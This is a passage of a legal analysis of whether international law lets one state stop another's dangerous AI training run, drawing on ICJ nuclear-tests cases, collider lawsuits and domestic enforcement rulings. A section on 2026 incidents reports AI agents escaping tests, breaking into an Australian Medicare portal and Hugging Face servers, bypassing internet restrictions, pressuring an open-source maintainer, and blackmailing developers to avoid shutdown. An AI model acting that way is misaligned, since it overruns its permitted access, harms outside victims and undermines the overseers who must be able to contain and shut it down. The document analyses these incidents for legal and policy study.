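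The rule gives State B a reason to seek a specific promise from State A through diplomacy. Suppose State A's president announces that the government will forbid the run until independent assessors put the risk below one in a million. That promise could bind State A without a treaty, and State B could rely on it without proving that any general rule covers AI. A statement that State A is "committed to safe innovation" would not be specific enough.

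A similar promise from the company would have no such effect, because the rule concerns declarations by states and a chief executive has no authority to commit State A. The company's promise to pause training when a test reveals a dangerous ability has legal force only if domestic law provides it. A customer or investor might sue if the promise was part of a contract or misled them, and California penalises a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. But the developer can usually rewrite its own policy, whereas the Court denied France the power to reconsider its declaration.

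State A can, however, turn the pledge into an obligation by writing it into a permit or publicly guaranteeing to enforce it. State A is then bound internationally by its own promise.

### New Zealand returns in 1995

The 1974 judgments allowed the applicants to return to the Court if anything affected the "basis" of the judgments. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced eight more tests in the South Pacific, this time underground. New Zealand went back to the Court in August. New Zealand argued that the tests could contaminate the sea, and that France could not lawfully conduct them until an environmental impact assessment had shown that they would not.

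The Court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three. According to the United Nations' summary of the order, *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the majority reasoned that the 1974 judgment rested on a French promise to stop *atmospheric* tests, so only new atmospheric tests could affect its basis. New Zealand could not start a new case because France had withdrawn its consent to the Court's jurisdiction after the first case. France had already carried out the first of six tests when the Court ruled, and it stopped testing in January 1996.

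Even Judge Shahabuddeen, whose later dissent on nuclear weapons greatly helps State B, voted with the majority. He shared many of New Zealand's concerns, but its 1973 application had described a dispute about the legality of atmospheric tests, and he did not think the Court could expand that dispute twenty-two years later.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1995) answered that New Zealand had complained in 1973 about radioactive contamination, and that its list of the rights at stake referred to nuclear tests in general. Weeramantry thought the Court should have examined whether New Zealand had made out a *prima facie* case, one strong enough to call for an answer. The burden would then have fallen on France. The other dissenters were Judge Koroma and Sir Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, which had appointed him for the case. Palmer thought the precautionary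 principle might already have become customary environmental law.

The dissenters had the better view of what New Zealand wanted in 1973, since a state that objects to fallout would object whether it came from tests above or below ground. But because the majority read the claim narrowly, State B should word its demands broadly. If State A promises only to forbid "pre-training runs above 10²⁶ operations", the company might reach the same abilities through a smaller run followed by extensive fine-tuning. State B should ask for a promise about the danger, such as a promise to forbid any training that carries more than a stated risk of catastrophe, and describe the dispute equally broadly if it goes to court.

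### The suits against the collider

The European laboratory CERN built the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre ring under the Swiss-French border. In March 2008, six months before it first circulated a beam, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to keep it from operating. They suggested it might end the world by creating a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, a "strangelet" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself, or a magnetic monopole that set off another runaway reaction.

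The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an impact statement for "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because American involvement was too small. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She also rejected claims based on European texts about precaution, which no treaty or statute had made part of American law. She acknowledged that the debate concerned people other than physicists, but thought it belonged in politics.

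The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on other grounds in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that Wagner had no standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. He had to show a "credible threat of harm", and a speculative fear was not enough. Even if he had shown a credible threat, the American government did not control the collider and he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so an order against the agencies would have changed nothing. The decision is unpublished and sets no general precedent.

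European plaintiffs did no better. Physics World reports that a Swiss suit failed because CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from legal process in both countries. A group around the German chemist Otto Rössler, whom Tan describes as the leader of a parallel effort, applied to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008. The court refused an emergency order within days, without making any finding about the physics, and never issued a judgment on the merits.

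The most informative ruling came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in February 2010. A German woman living in Switzerland argued that her right to life obliged the German government to use its membership of CERN to act against the experiments. The court declined to hear her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the harm could happen. A general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. She had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster she feared, even if that disaster was the destruction of the Earth. Otherwise, the court warned, opponents could block any research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause.

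Most of these grounds would not help State A. It controls the data centres on its territory, so it could not use the American government's defence that somebody else was in charge. An AI company has no treaty immunity like CERN's. The German requirement is the serious one, and it is a sensible test for State B's case. State B would probably satisfy it, because the company's own assessors have described how the system might escape control. But showing that a danger is conceivable only gets a complaint heard and does not prove that the government must stop the project.

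### How a court could judge a tiny chance of disaster

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked what a judge should do if a case like the collider suits survived the jurisdictional objections. He found that three familiar legal tools fail when the alleged harm is the end of the world.

One is the test for a preliminary injunction, the American counterpart of provisional measures. A judge compares the harm that each side would suffer and considers how likely the plaintiff is to win. If the harm on one side is everyone's death, even a very weak claim may seem to justify an injunction. Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem, because a nearly infinite loss outweighs any benefit at almost any probability. The rules on expert evidence do not help either, since most people who understand collider physics well enough to testify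 work in the field and want its experiments to go ahead. A thesis by Arvidsson (2023) that builds on Johnson's work also lists the lack of disinterested experts among the main obstacles.

Johnson proposes that when the science is too hard for a judge to assess directly, the judge should examine the people and the process behind a safety claim. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, and whether anyone independent checked them. The judge would also ask whether the reviewers' careers depended on the project and whether the organisation discouraged dissent. Judges routinely ask such questions about hospitals and engineering firms.

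In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) defends this kind of qualitative reasoning and insists that courts "can and must" evaluate the risks. He also warns that how the question of risk is framed can protect an experiment from challenge. An assessment of State A's data centre that ignored the model would have this effect.

A critic might object that this method judges a project by its sponsors' motives, although a biased physicist can still be right. That is true, but the probability that an argument is wrong matters a great deal when the argument claims that a risk is tiny. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg made this point about the collider in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The total chance of disaster has two parts:

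P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious error. If such an error would mean the risk is actually one in 10,000, the total risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

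The same formula gives a different result for the training run. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assessors' method is worthless, and that the run is perfectly safe if it is. The risk then falls from 1% to 0.5%, which is still an expected loss of 4 million lives. Doubts about experts can therefore multiply a very small estimate many times over, but they reduce a large one only modestly unless they are overwhelming. State A would have to show that the estimate is almost certainly baseless, not merely uncertain.

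This reasoning still needs the German court's filter, because anyone can say that an argument may be flawed. Without some account of how the disaster would then happen, the second half of the formula is a guess.

### Safety reviews and developers' estimates

CERN responded to fears about the collider by publishing its reasoning. The Hawaii court quoted the conclusion of a 2008 report by CERN's safety assessment group, which found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. The main argument was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays strike the Earth at energies above the collider's, and over the planet's history they have produced as many such collisions as about a million collider programmes.

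This argument had a gap. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while one created in the collider might move slowly enough to stay inside the Earth. Physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and found that such stars have survived for billions of years. Most of the physicists who wrote the report worked at CERN, the kind of connection Johnson would have a judge examine. But they set out each step, so physicists elsewhere could look for errors.

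AI developers have published nothing equivalent about the chance of a global catastrophe, though their leaders sometimes give numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly with AI. That was a personal judgement about the technology as a whole over an unstated period, so a court could not use it to calculate the risk of a particular training run. Developers also publish tests of what their finished models can do, such as helping with a cyberattack. These tests are closer to evidence, but they measure the abilities of existing models, not the probability that the next one will escape control. There is also no equivalent of the cosmic-ray record, because large AI models do not occur in nature.

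State B's hypothetical case is also unusual because the warning comes from the company itself, whereas the collider's opponents were outsiders who contradicted the people running the project. Judges tend to trust statements that go against the speaker's interest. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ gave particular weight to officials' public statements when they acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own state. The company's assessors are not officials of State A, but their estimate deserves extra weight for a similar reason.

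State A could reply that a warning can also be advertising, because calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. That suspicion is fair for public remarks but less convincing for an internal assessment. A judge could test it by asking whether the company acted on its risk estimate, for example by buying insurance or tightening its security.

### Getting the dispute to the ICJ

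The ICJ can decide a case between State A and State B only if both have consented. A state can consent in advance to nearly all disputes through a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, as more than 70 states have done. It can also join a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, or agree to a particular case, before or after the other side files it.

The United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, have no declarations in force. The United States ended its declaration after the Court accepted jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case in 1984. The People's Republic of China announced in 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's declaration, and it has never made one of its own. Both countries rejected the automatic jurisdiction clause in the Genocide Convention when they ratified it. If State A were either country, State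 B would need another treaty that covered the dispute, or State A's agreement.

Under the Marshall Islands judgments, State B must make its legal objection clear to State A before it files. If State A has made a declaration, the objection warns it that a lawsuit may follow, and it might then withdraw the declaration or exclude disputes about AI. France withdrew from the General Act and its declaration in January 1974, but this did not end the pending cases, because the Court's jurisdiction depends on the consent in force when the applicant files. State B should therefore read State A's declaration before sending its first note. If State A has promised six months' notice of any change, State B has time to negotiate. If not, State B should set a short deadline for a reply and have its application ready.

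State B would request provisional measures on the day it files. The Court now requires more than it did in 1973. The rights the applicant claims must be at least plausible, the requested measures must protect those rights, and there must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. In 2006 the Court refused to suspend construction of the pulp mills in Uruguay because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat to the river.

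A 1% chance of catastrophe may not seem "imminent" to judges who apply that test strictly. State B has a stronger procedural argument. If State A owes it an assessment before the run, that right is lost once the run is over, whatever the model turns out to do, so the harm to the right is nearly certain and irreversible. The Court could order State A to suspend the run until it has completed an assessment, without deciding how likely the catastrophe is. An order within six weeks, as in 1973, would also come soon enough to affect a computation lasting several months.

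### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion would avoid the problem of consent. The General Assembly would have to request it, and no state has a veto there. In 1994 the Assembly voted to request an opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, although most nuclear powers opposed the request.

The climate request, which more than 130 countries supported according to the United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024), is a more recent model. A request on AI could adapt its two questions by asking what international law requires of a state whose companies plan to train a system that may cause catastrophic harm abroad, and what follows if the state does not comply. The request should mention training expressly, because the Court might otherwise discuss only AI in use, as it limited New Zealand's case to atmospheric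 tests.

State B would do better to go through the Assembly than through a specialised UN agency, which may ask the Court only about matters within its own work. The Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question on nuclear weapons because, as Ranganathan explains, it thought the legality of using them was irrelevant to the organisation's task of dealing with their health effects. An agency concerned with telecommunications or education could face the same objection if it asked about catastrophic AI.

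An advisory opinion would come too late for this run. The Assembly requested the climate opinion on 29 March 2023 (PINA, *UN General Assembly to consider landmark resolution following the ICJ Advisory Opinion*, 2026), and the Court delivered it almost 28 months later. A developer could finish several training runs in that time. An advisory opinion would be more useful for later runs, since it could settle whether the no-harm rule covers software, the weakest point in State B's case.

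No state appears to have formally proposed that the General Assembly request an advisory opinion on AI training from the International Court of Justice. The Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025 on military AI was milder. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could share their views on existing and emerging proposals for rules. A group of small states without AI industries could still propose a request, as Vanuatu did on the climate, and would need a majority of the members voting.

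## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as state practice

State B could make a more direct argument if governments had started to treat dangerous AI development as a breach of international law. They had several opportunities to do so in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) broke into outside systems during training or testing. In most cases private companies were running the agents, so those break-ins are not themselves state practice. A new customary rule could come only from how governments responded and whether they thought the law required that response.

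### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident gave one state the best opportunity to make a claim against another. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australia's spending on medicines in an internal test. On 18 June it broke into a statistics service of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained the ability to write files to the server. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

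Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports that the agent tried other routes after the portal had repeatedly blocked it. OpenAI's models also tried to get into the websites of a national health institute and two state agencies. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* mentions some doubt about whether the agent hacked the portal or only read published information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had reached non-public files.

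OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell the government, by email to a public mailbox that officials check once a day. According to a Russian news report, *Агент OpenAI самовольно взломал правительственный сайт Австралии* (2026), the message took five more days to reach the responsible minister and the prime minister.

Albanese announced the incident in New York on 23 September. He called it unacceptable, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and said there would be legal consequences. Australia's cyber agency led the investigation, which the police might join. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying the access happened "during internal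 training and evaluation".

All these steps are matters of Australian law and politics. Albanese directed his reported complaints at OpenAI, and no Australian minister appears to have accused the United States, where the company is based, of breaching a duty to Australia.

State A might cite this restraint as evidence that no such duty exists. Silence can help create customary law. Judge Manfred Lachs of Poland, dissenting in the North Sea cases, recalled that the first satellites crossed other countries without permission and nobody protested, which he thought had established the freedom of outer space within a remarkably short time. But under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a state's silence counts as acceptance only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

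Australia had other reasons not to accuse the United States. The known damage was slight and probably did not count as significant harm under the no-harm rule. Australia would also have struggled to prove that the American government knew of the danger, since OpenAI itself did not discover the access until August. The two countries are also allies, and Cory Alpert expected this to shape the response in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*. Alpert observed that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political choice if the agent had come from a Russian or Chinese entity. Australia's silence is therefore weak evidence on whether a host state has a duty to prevent such incidents.

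### Hugging Face and the September training run

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents got out of a cybersecurity test and took control of some of the servers of Hugging Face, a New York-based company that hosts AI models and data. Both companies were American, so other governments had little reason to make a claim against the United States over the incident.

The American authorities treated the intrusion as a domestic matter. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* (2026) notes that it was reported to the FBI, and The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved. According to Thinkable Review, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the view that companies must answer for the systems they create, and rejected "a bunch of agents" as an excuse from OpenAI.

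It is less clear how American law would make them liable. One proposal in the Mondaq article is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which would not require a victim to prove carelessness. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for developers. State A therefore could not simply reply to State B that its ordinary courts already deter reckless training.

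Another OpenAI incident did involve a foreign country. In the spring, a swarm of the company's agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The takeover became public only in September. Germany does not appear to have made a legal claim against the United States either, although its chancellor later signed a joint appeal for control of the most advanced models.

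The incident closest to the invented case happened on 20 September, during a training run rather than a test. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got around a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training of its most capable models. No government appears to have called the incident a breach of international law, and it had no obvious foreign victim who could have complained.

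OpenAI's pause cannot count towards a customary rule, because a company's decision is not state practice. But it weakens any argument State A might make that stopping a run once it has begun is impractical, because a leading developer stopped one on its own initiative over an incident that had caused no known damage.

### What international lawyers said

On 16 September, a week before Australia announced the Medicare incident, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to a group of experts who issue statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 leaders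 in the field have signed each statement and that the group plans to address AI.

In an earlier article for the *Yale Law Journal*, Walton argued that the duty to prevent and redress cross-border harm could cover low-intensity cyberattacks, which fall below the thresholds for unlawful force and intervention. The agents' break-ins are of similar intensity, so her argument could apply to them without a new treaty. The Just Security article on AI agents that accepts a duty of care for host states goes further in one respect, extending the duty to harm suffered by private companies and individuals abroad. That would matter if the next victim were a company like Hugging Face but outside the host state.

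In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2 October 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem argued that the incidents had so far involved relations among companies or between companies and governments, but that similar incidents might soon affect relations between states. Her example is a model that a state uses for its own defence and that, without its operators' knowledge, launches an operation against another state.

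She asks whether a state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to. She starts from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' restatement of the law on cyber operations. Under the manual, a state may violate another state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over its government's functions. A break-in at a government health service might fit the second description. But the obligation to respect sovereignty binds states, and some lawyers dispute that it exists as a separate rule.

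International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) suggests that the law is gradually moving away from intent and towards effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, partly because nobody can reconstruct the mental state behind an opaque system. This shift would help a state injured by another government's AI, but State B does not need it, because the no-harm rule does not depend on intent.

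Something close to Van Benthem's example has already happened. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in ten of 122 test sessions. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to pressure its maintainer. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains that the conduct of a state's own organs counts as the state's conduct. If the agent had broken into a foreign ministry, Britain could not have blamed a private company, as the United States could in the Medicare case.

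### Signs that governments recognise a duty

International officials came closest to asking for a rule on dangerous development. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines and independent verification. This is almost exactly what State B wants from State A. But a UN official's speech does not express any state's legal views, and The Next Web points out that the Council cannot bind states. His request that countries agree on red lines also suggests that they have not done so yet.

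The best evidence from governments themselves is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. The text mentions AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. It also states that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

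That sentence helps State B because it implies that existing law applies to development as well as use. It does not identify that law, however, and governments could disagree about its content, as they have about due diligence in cyberspace.

The rest of the appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. A Greek report, enikos.gr's *AI*, points out that it does not ask for a slowdown or pause. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency by the end of October. That is a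 small minority of the world's governments, and far fewer than the 141 that voted for the climate resolution in May.

Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the United States and China to reach a pact like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. State A could argue that a call for a treaty implies that existing law does not settle the matter. That does not necessarily follow, because states often write treaties to spell out duties they already recognise. The General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law in 1946, two years before states adopted the Genocide Convention, though no comparable declaration preceded Albanese's proposal.

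The Security Council's meeting on 23 September is weaker evidence of state practice than its setting suggests. The Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026) describes warnings from company executives, who do not speak for states. The meeting does show that the Council's members, including the United States and China, heard about the danger from the people building the technology.

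### The American and Chinese positions

*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the day after the joint appeal, President Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the General Assembly. A week later he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, in the words of an Associated Press headline. Because these are official statements by the head of a state that hosts several leading developers, they count heavily against a new rule of restraint.

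On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

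That phrase makes the accord poor evidence of *opinio juris*, because a moral duty is not a legal one. The accord is also an arrangement between a government and companies, with no promise to other countries. It still has practical value to State B, because if the United States can persuade its largest developers to accept outside auditors, a host state will find it harder to claim that it lacks the means for such oversight.

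China's position is similar in effect. Writing in August, Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, saw no prospect of an arms-control-style agreement with the United States on powerful models, because China would regard it as containment. The two countries did agree at their September summit to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, sees such emergency measures as perhaps the minimum common ground available. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reports that they agreed to keep talking. Neither the hotline nor the talks commit either country to stopping a dangerous training run.

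### Why the hosts' views carry extra weight

In the North Sea judgment, the Court accepted that a customary rule could form in a short time, so the fact that these incidents happened within a few months does not rule one out. But it required practice in that period to include states "whose interests are specially affected". The Court was considering a rule on seabed boundaries, which matters more to coastal states than to landlocked ones.

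The International Law Commission explained in 2018 that "specially affected" states are those particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. It warned that the term is not a measure of a state's power. On that definition, the United States and China count because so much advanced training takes place in them. A claim that custom already restricts training would be weak if both continued such training without accepting any duty to restrict it.

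Judge Shahabuddeen objected to this way of counting in his 1996 dissent. He wrote that when a weapon could destroy all states, every state is specially affected, because all would suffer the consequences of its use. The same reasoning would give State B's opinion as much weight as State A's. It is a fair answer to the idea that those who create a danger should have the main say over its legality. But the majority gave weight to the nuclear powers' continuing practice of deterrence when it considered whether custom banned nuclear weapons, and a court would probably give similar weight to the practice of states that host AI companies.

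International law also exempts a state from a new customary rule if the state objects clearly and persistently while the rule is still forming. Trump's speech could be the beginning of such an objection, but it would not free the United States from the no-harm rule, because that rule had already formed. Trump also rejected international *control* of AI, which is different from claiming a right to let American companies injure other countries.

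State B's better argument is therefore that a general duty already exists and that the 2026 incidents affect what that duty requires. It should not argue that the incidents created a customary ban on dangerous training.

### Whether later harm is now foreseeable

A government can no longer say, as it could before July 2026, that no AI agent has ever escaped from a test and attacked outsiders on its own. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks that proving someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was discussing civil claims in the United States, but international law also judges foreseeability by what a properly informed observer would have known.

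Governments will find it difficult to plead ignorance. The joint appeal describes the incidents, so a signatory that hosts a developer can hardly deny knowing about them. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, on the day the appeal was launched, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on safety and the risks from loss of human control. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes a blunter warning from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

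Knowledge of this kind increases the care that due diligence requires. Luo (2026) draws on the same duty in a proposal for regulating computing providers, and would likewise make the providers' obligations depend partly on knowledge of the risk. After 2026, State A could not reasonably let a company train a highly capable agent without checking how well the company can contain it.

But the incidents have made another break-in foreseeable, not the death of a tenth of humanity. Suppose the company in State A reached its 1% estimate by multiplying a 5% chance that the system escapes by a 20% chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. The incidents suggest that the first figure is too low, because agents escaped from tests at more than one developer within a few months, and that the second is too high, because none of the escapes appears to have done lasting harm. If the assessors changed the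 figures to 50% and 2%, the estimate would still be 1%.

State A could fairly say that the incidents did not change the risk of catastrophe. State B could reply that small escapes by today's agents reveal little about what a more capable system would do, and that the first step towards the feared disaster is no longer hypothetical. This reply is persuasive to a limited extent, because a court that doubted whether an AI system could escape during training now has examples of agents evading their restrictions, which make the company's account of the danger more credible.

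The incidents most clearly strengthen the duty to warn. The Commission's articles on prevention require a host state to notify other states of an emergency without delay, by the fastest means available. Australia instead learned of the Medicare access from a company's email, 84 days after the access occurred. The joint appeal calls for shared reporting of serious incidents, and the hotline between the United States and China serves a similar purpose, so the two main host states and their critics are moving in the same direction on this point.

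Nuclear law developed in this way. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl and the Soviet Union's delay in disclosing it, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. States could still build reactors under it. Before the run begins, State B could similarly ask State A to enact a law requiring the company to report any escape within hours, and to promise to pass the report on.

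## How a state's duty reaches a company

Suppose the International Court of Justice orders State A to suspend the training run until State A has assessed the danger. The order binds State A, but the company is not a party to the case and has broken no rule of international law. An official or judge who wants to stop the run still needs the power to do so under State A's own law. Without that power, State A would remain in breach of international law, and its officials would have no lawful way to end the breach.

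State A could not use the limits of its own law as an excuse, any more than Britain could in the Alabama arbitration. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies the same principle to treaties, and the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility extend it to other obligations. State A would have to change its law, but a training run that lasts only months might finish before the change took effect. Courts and governments in different countries have very different powers to act in the meantime, as Dutch and American rulings show.

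### The Dutch order to cut emissions

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued its government for doing too little about climate change and won in three courts. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, although no Dutch statute set that target. The government had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, when it lowered its goal to 20% as part of an EU target.

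The judges could act without a statute because Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch Constitution require courts to apply binding treaty provisions, even when legislation conflicts with them. The duty came from the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges applied the European Court's test of a "real and immediate" risk, and took "immediate" to mean that the risk directly threatens people, not that the harm will come soon. They also held that the duty applies even when it is uncertain whether the danger will materialise.

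The judges took the 25% figure from climate science and diplomacy. The IPCC had reported in 2007 that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020, and governments had repeated that range at climate conferences ever since. Because the Dutch government could not explain why a smaller cut was responsible, the judges held it to the bottom of the range.

The government objected that the order amounted to telling parliament what to enact. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that a court may order the state to reach a goal but may not order legislation with particular content. One reason for this limit was that a civil judgment binds only the parties, while a statute would also bind companies that had no chance to argue their case.

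The order Urgenda won forced the state to act, but the state still needed a law to close a power station. A Dutch act of December 2019 banned burning coal to generate electricity, starting with the Hemweg power station in Amsterdam, which its owner, Vattenfall, closed that month. The government agreed to pay Vattenfall €52.5 million in compensation.

### An international judgment in a Texas court

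American courts are much less willing to enforce an international duty directly. In 2004 the ICJ held that the United States had failed to tell 51 named Mexican nationals that they could ask their consulate for help, and that American courts had to review their convictions and sentences. One of the 51 was José Medellín, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for murder. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ICJ's judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was enforceable law in Texas.

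Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the United States had an international obligation to comply. But he held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress implements it by statute or the treaty itself shows that it was meant to be "self-executing". Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He added that nobody had identified a country whose courts treat ICJ judgments as binding domestic law.

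The President could not turn such a treaty into domestic law, because that is a task for Congress. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed only with the result. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented with two colleagues, arguing that the treaties made the judgment enforceable in American courts.

Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, three weeks after the ICJ had ordered the United States to prevent it. The ICJ later found that the United States had breached that order. If State B obtained provisional measures against the United States, the developer could similarly finish the training run without breaking American law.

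State B would probably not do better with an injunction from its own courts. The U.S. Supreme Court has observed that American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments that grant injunctions against private parties.

### The seized steel mills

A president could not stop the training run on the basis of its danger alone. When American steelworkers were about to strike in April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The government argued that a halt in production would cause a "national catastrophe", but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the seizure by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

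Justice Hugo Black wrote that President Truman's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but it admitted that it had not met them. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. Black thought Truman's order resembled a statute because it announced a policy, set rules of conduct and authorised an official to make more rules. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress "in both good and bad times". Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two other dissenters thought a president could act in an emergency to keep steel production going until Congress decided what to do.

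Later courts have relied more on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. He called the middle ground, where Congress has done neither, a "zone of twilight". A president who stopped a training run would be in this zone if Congress had neither granted nor refused the power to do so, which is a better position than Truman's. But the president would still be telling a private company what it may do with its own computers, which is the kind of rule Black reserved for Congress.

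### Custom in national courts

Medellín concerned treaties, whereas State B relies mainly on customary law. In The Paquete Habana (1900), the US Supreme Court applied custom directly. During the 1898 war with Spain, the American navy had captured two Cuban fishing boats and sold them as prizes of war. The Court held that custom protected coastal fishing boats from capture, and it ordered the government to pay the owners. Justice Horace Gray wrote that "international law is part of our law". But he added that courts turn to custom where there is no treaty and no "controlling executive or legislative act or judicial decision". On that wording, an official American decision to let the run proceed might displace the custom State B relies on.

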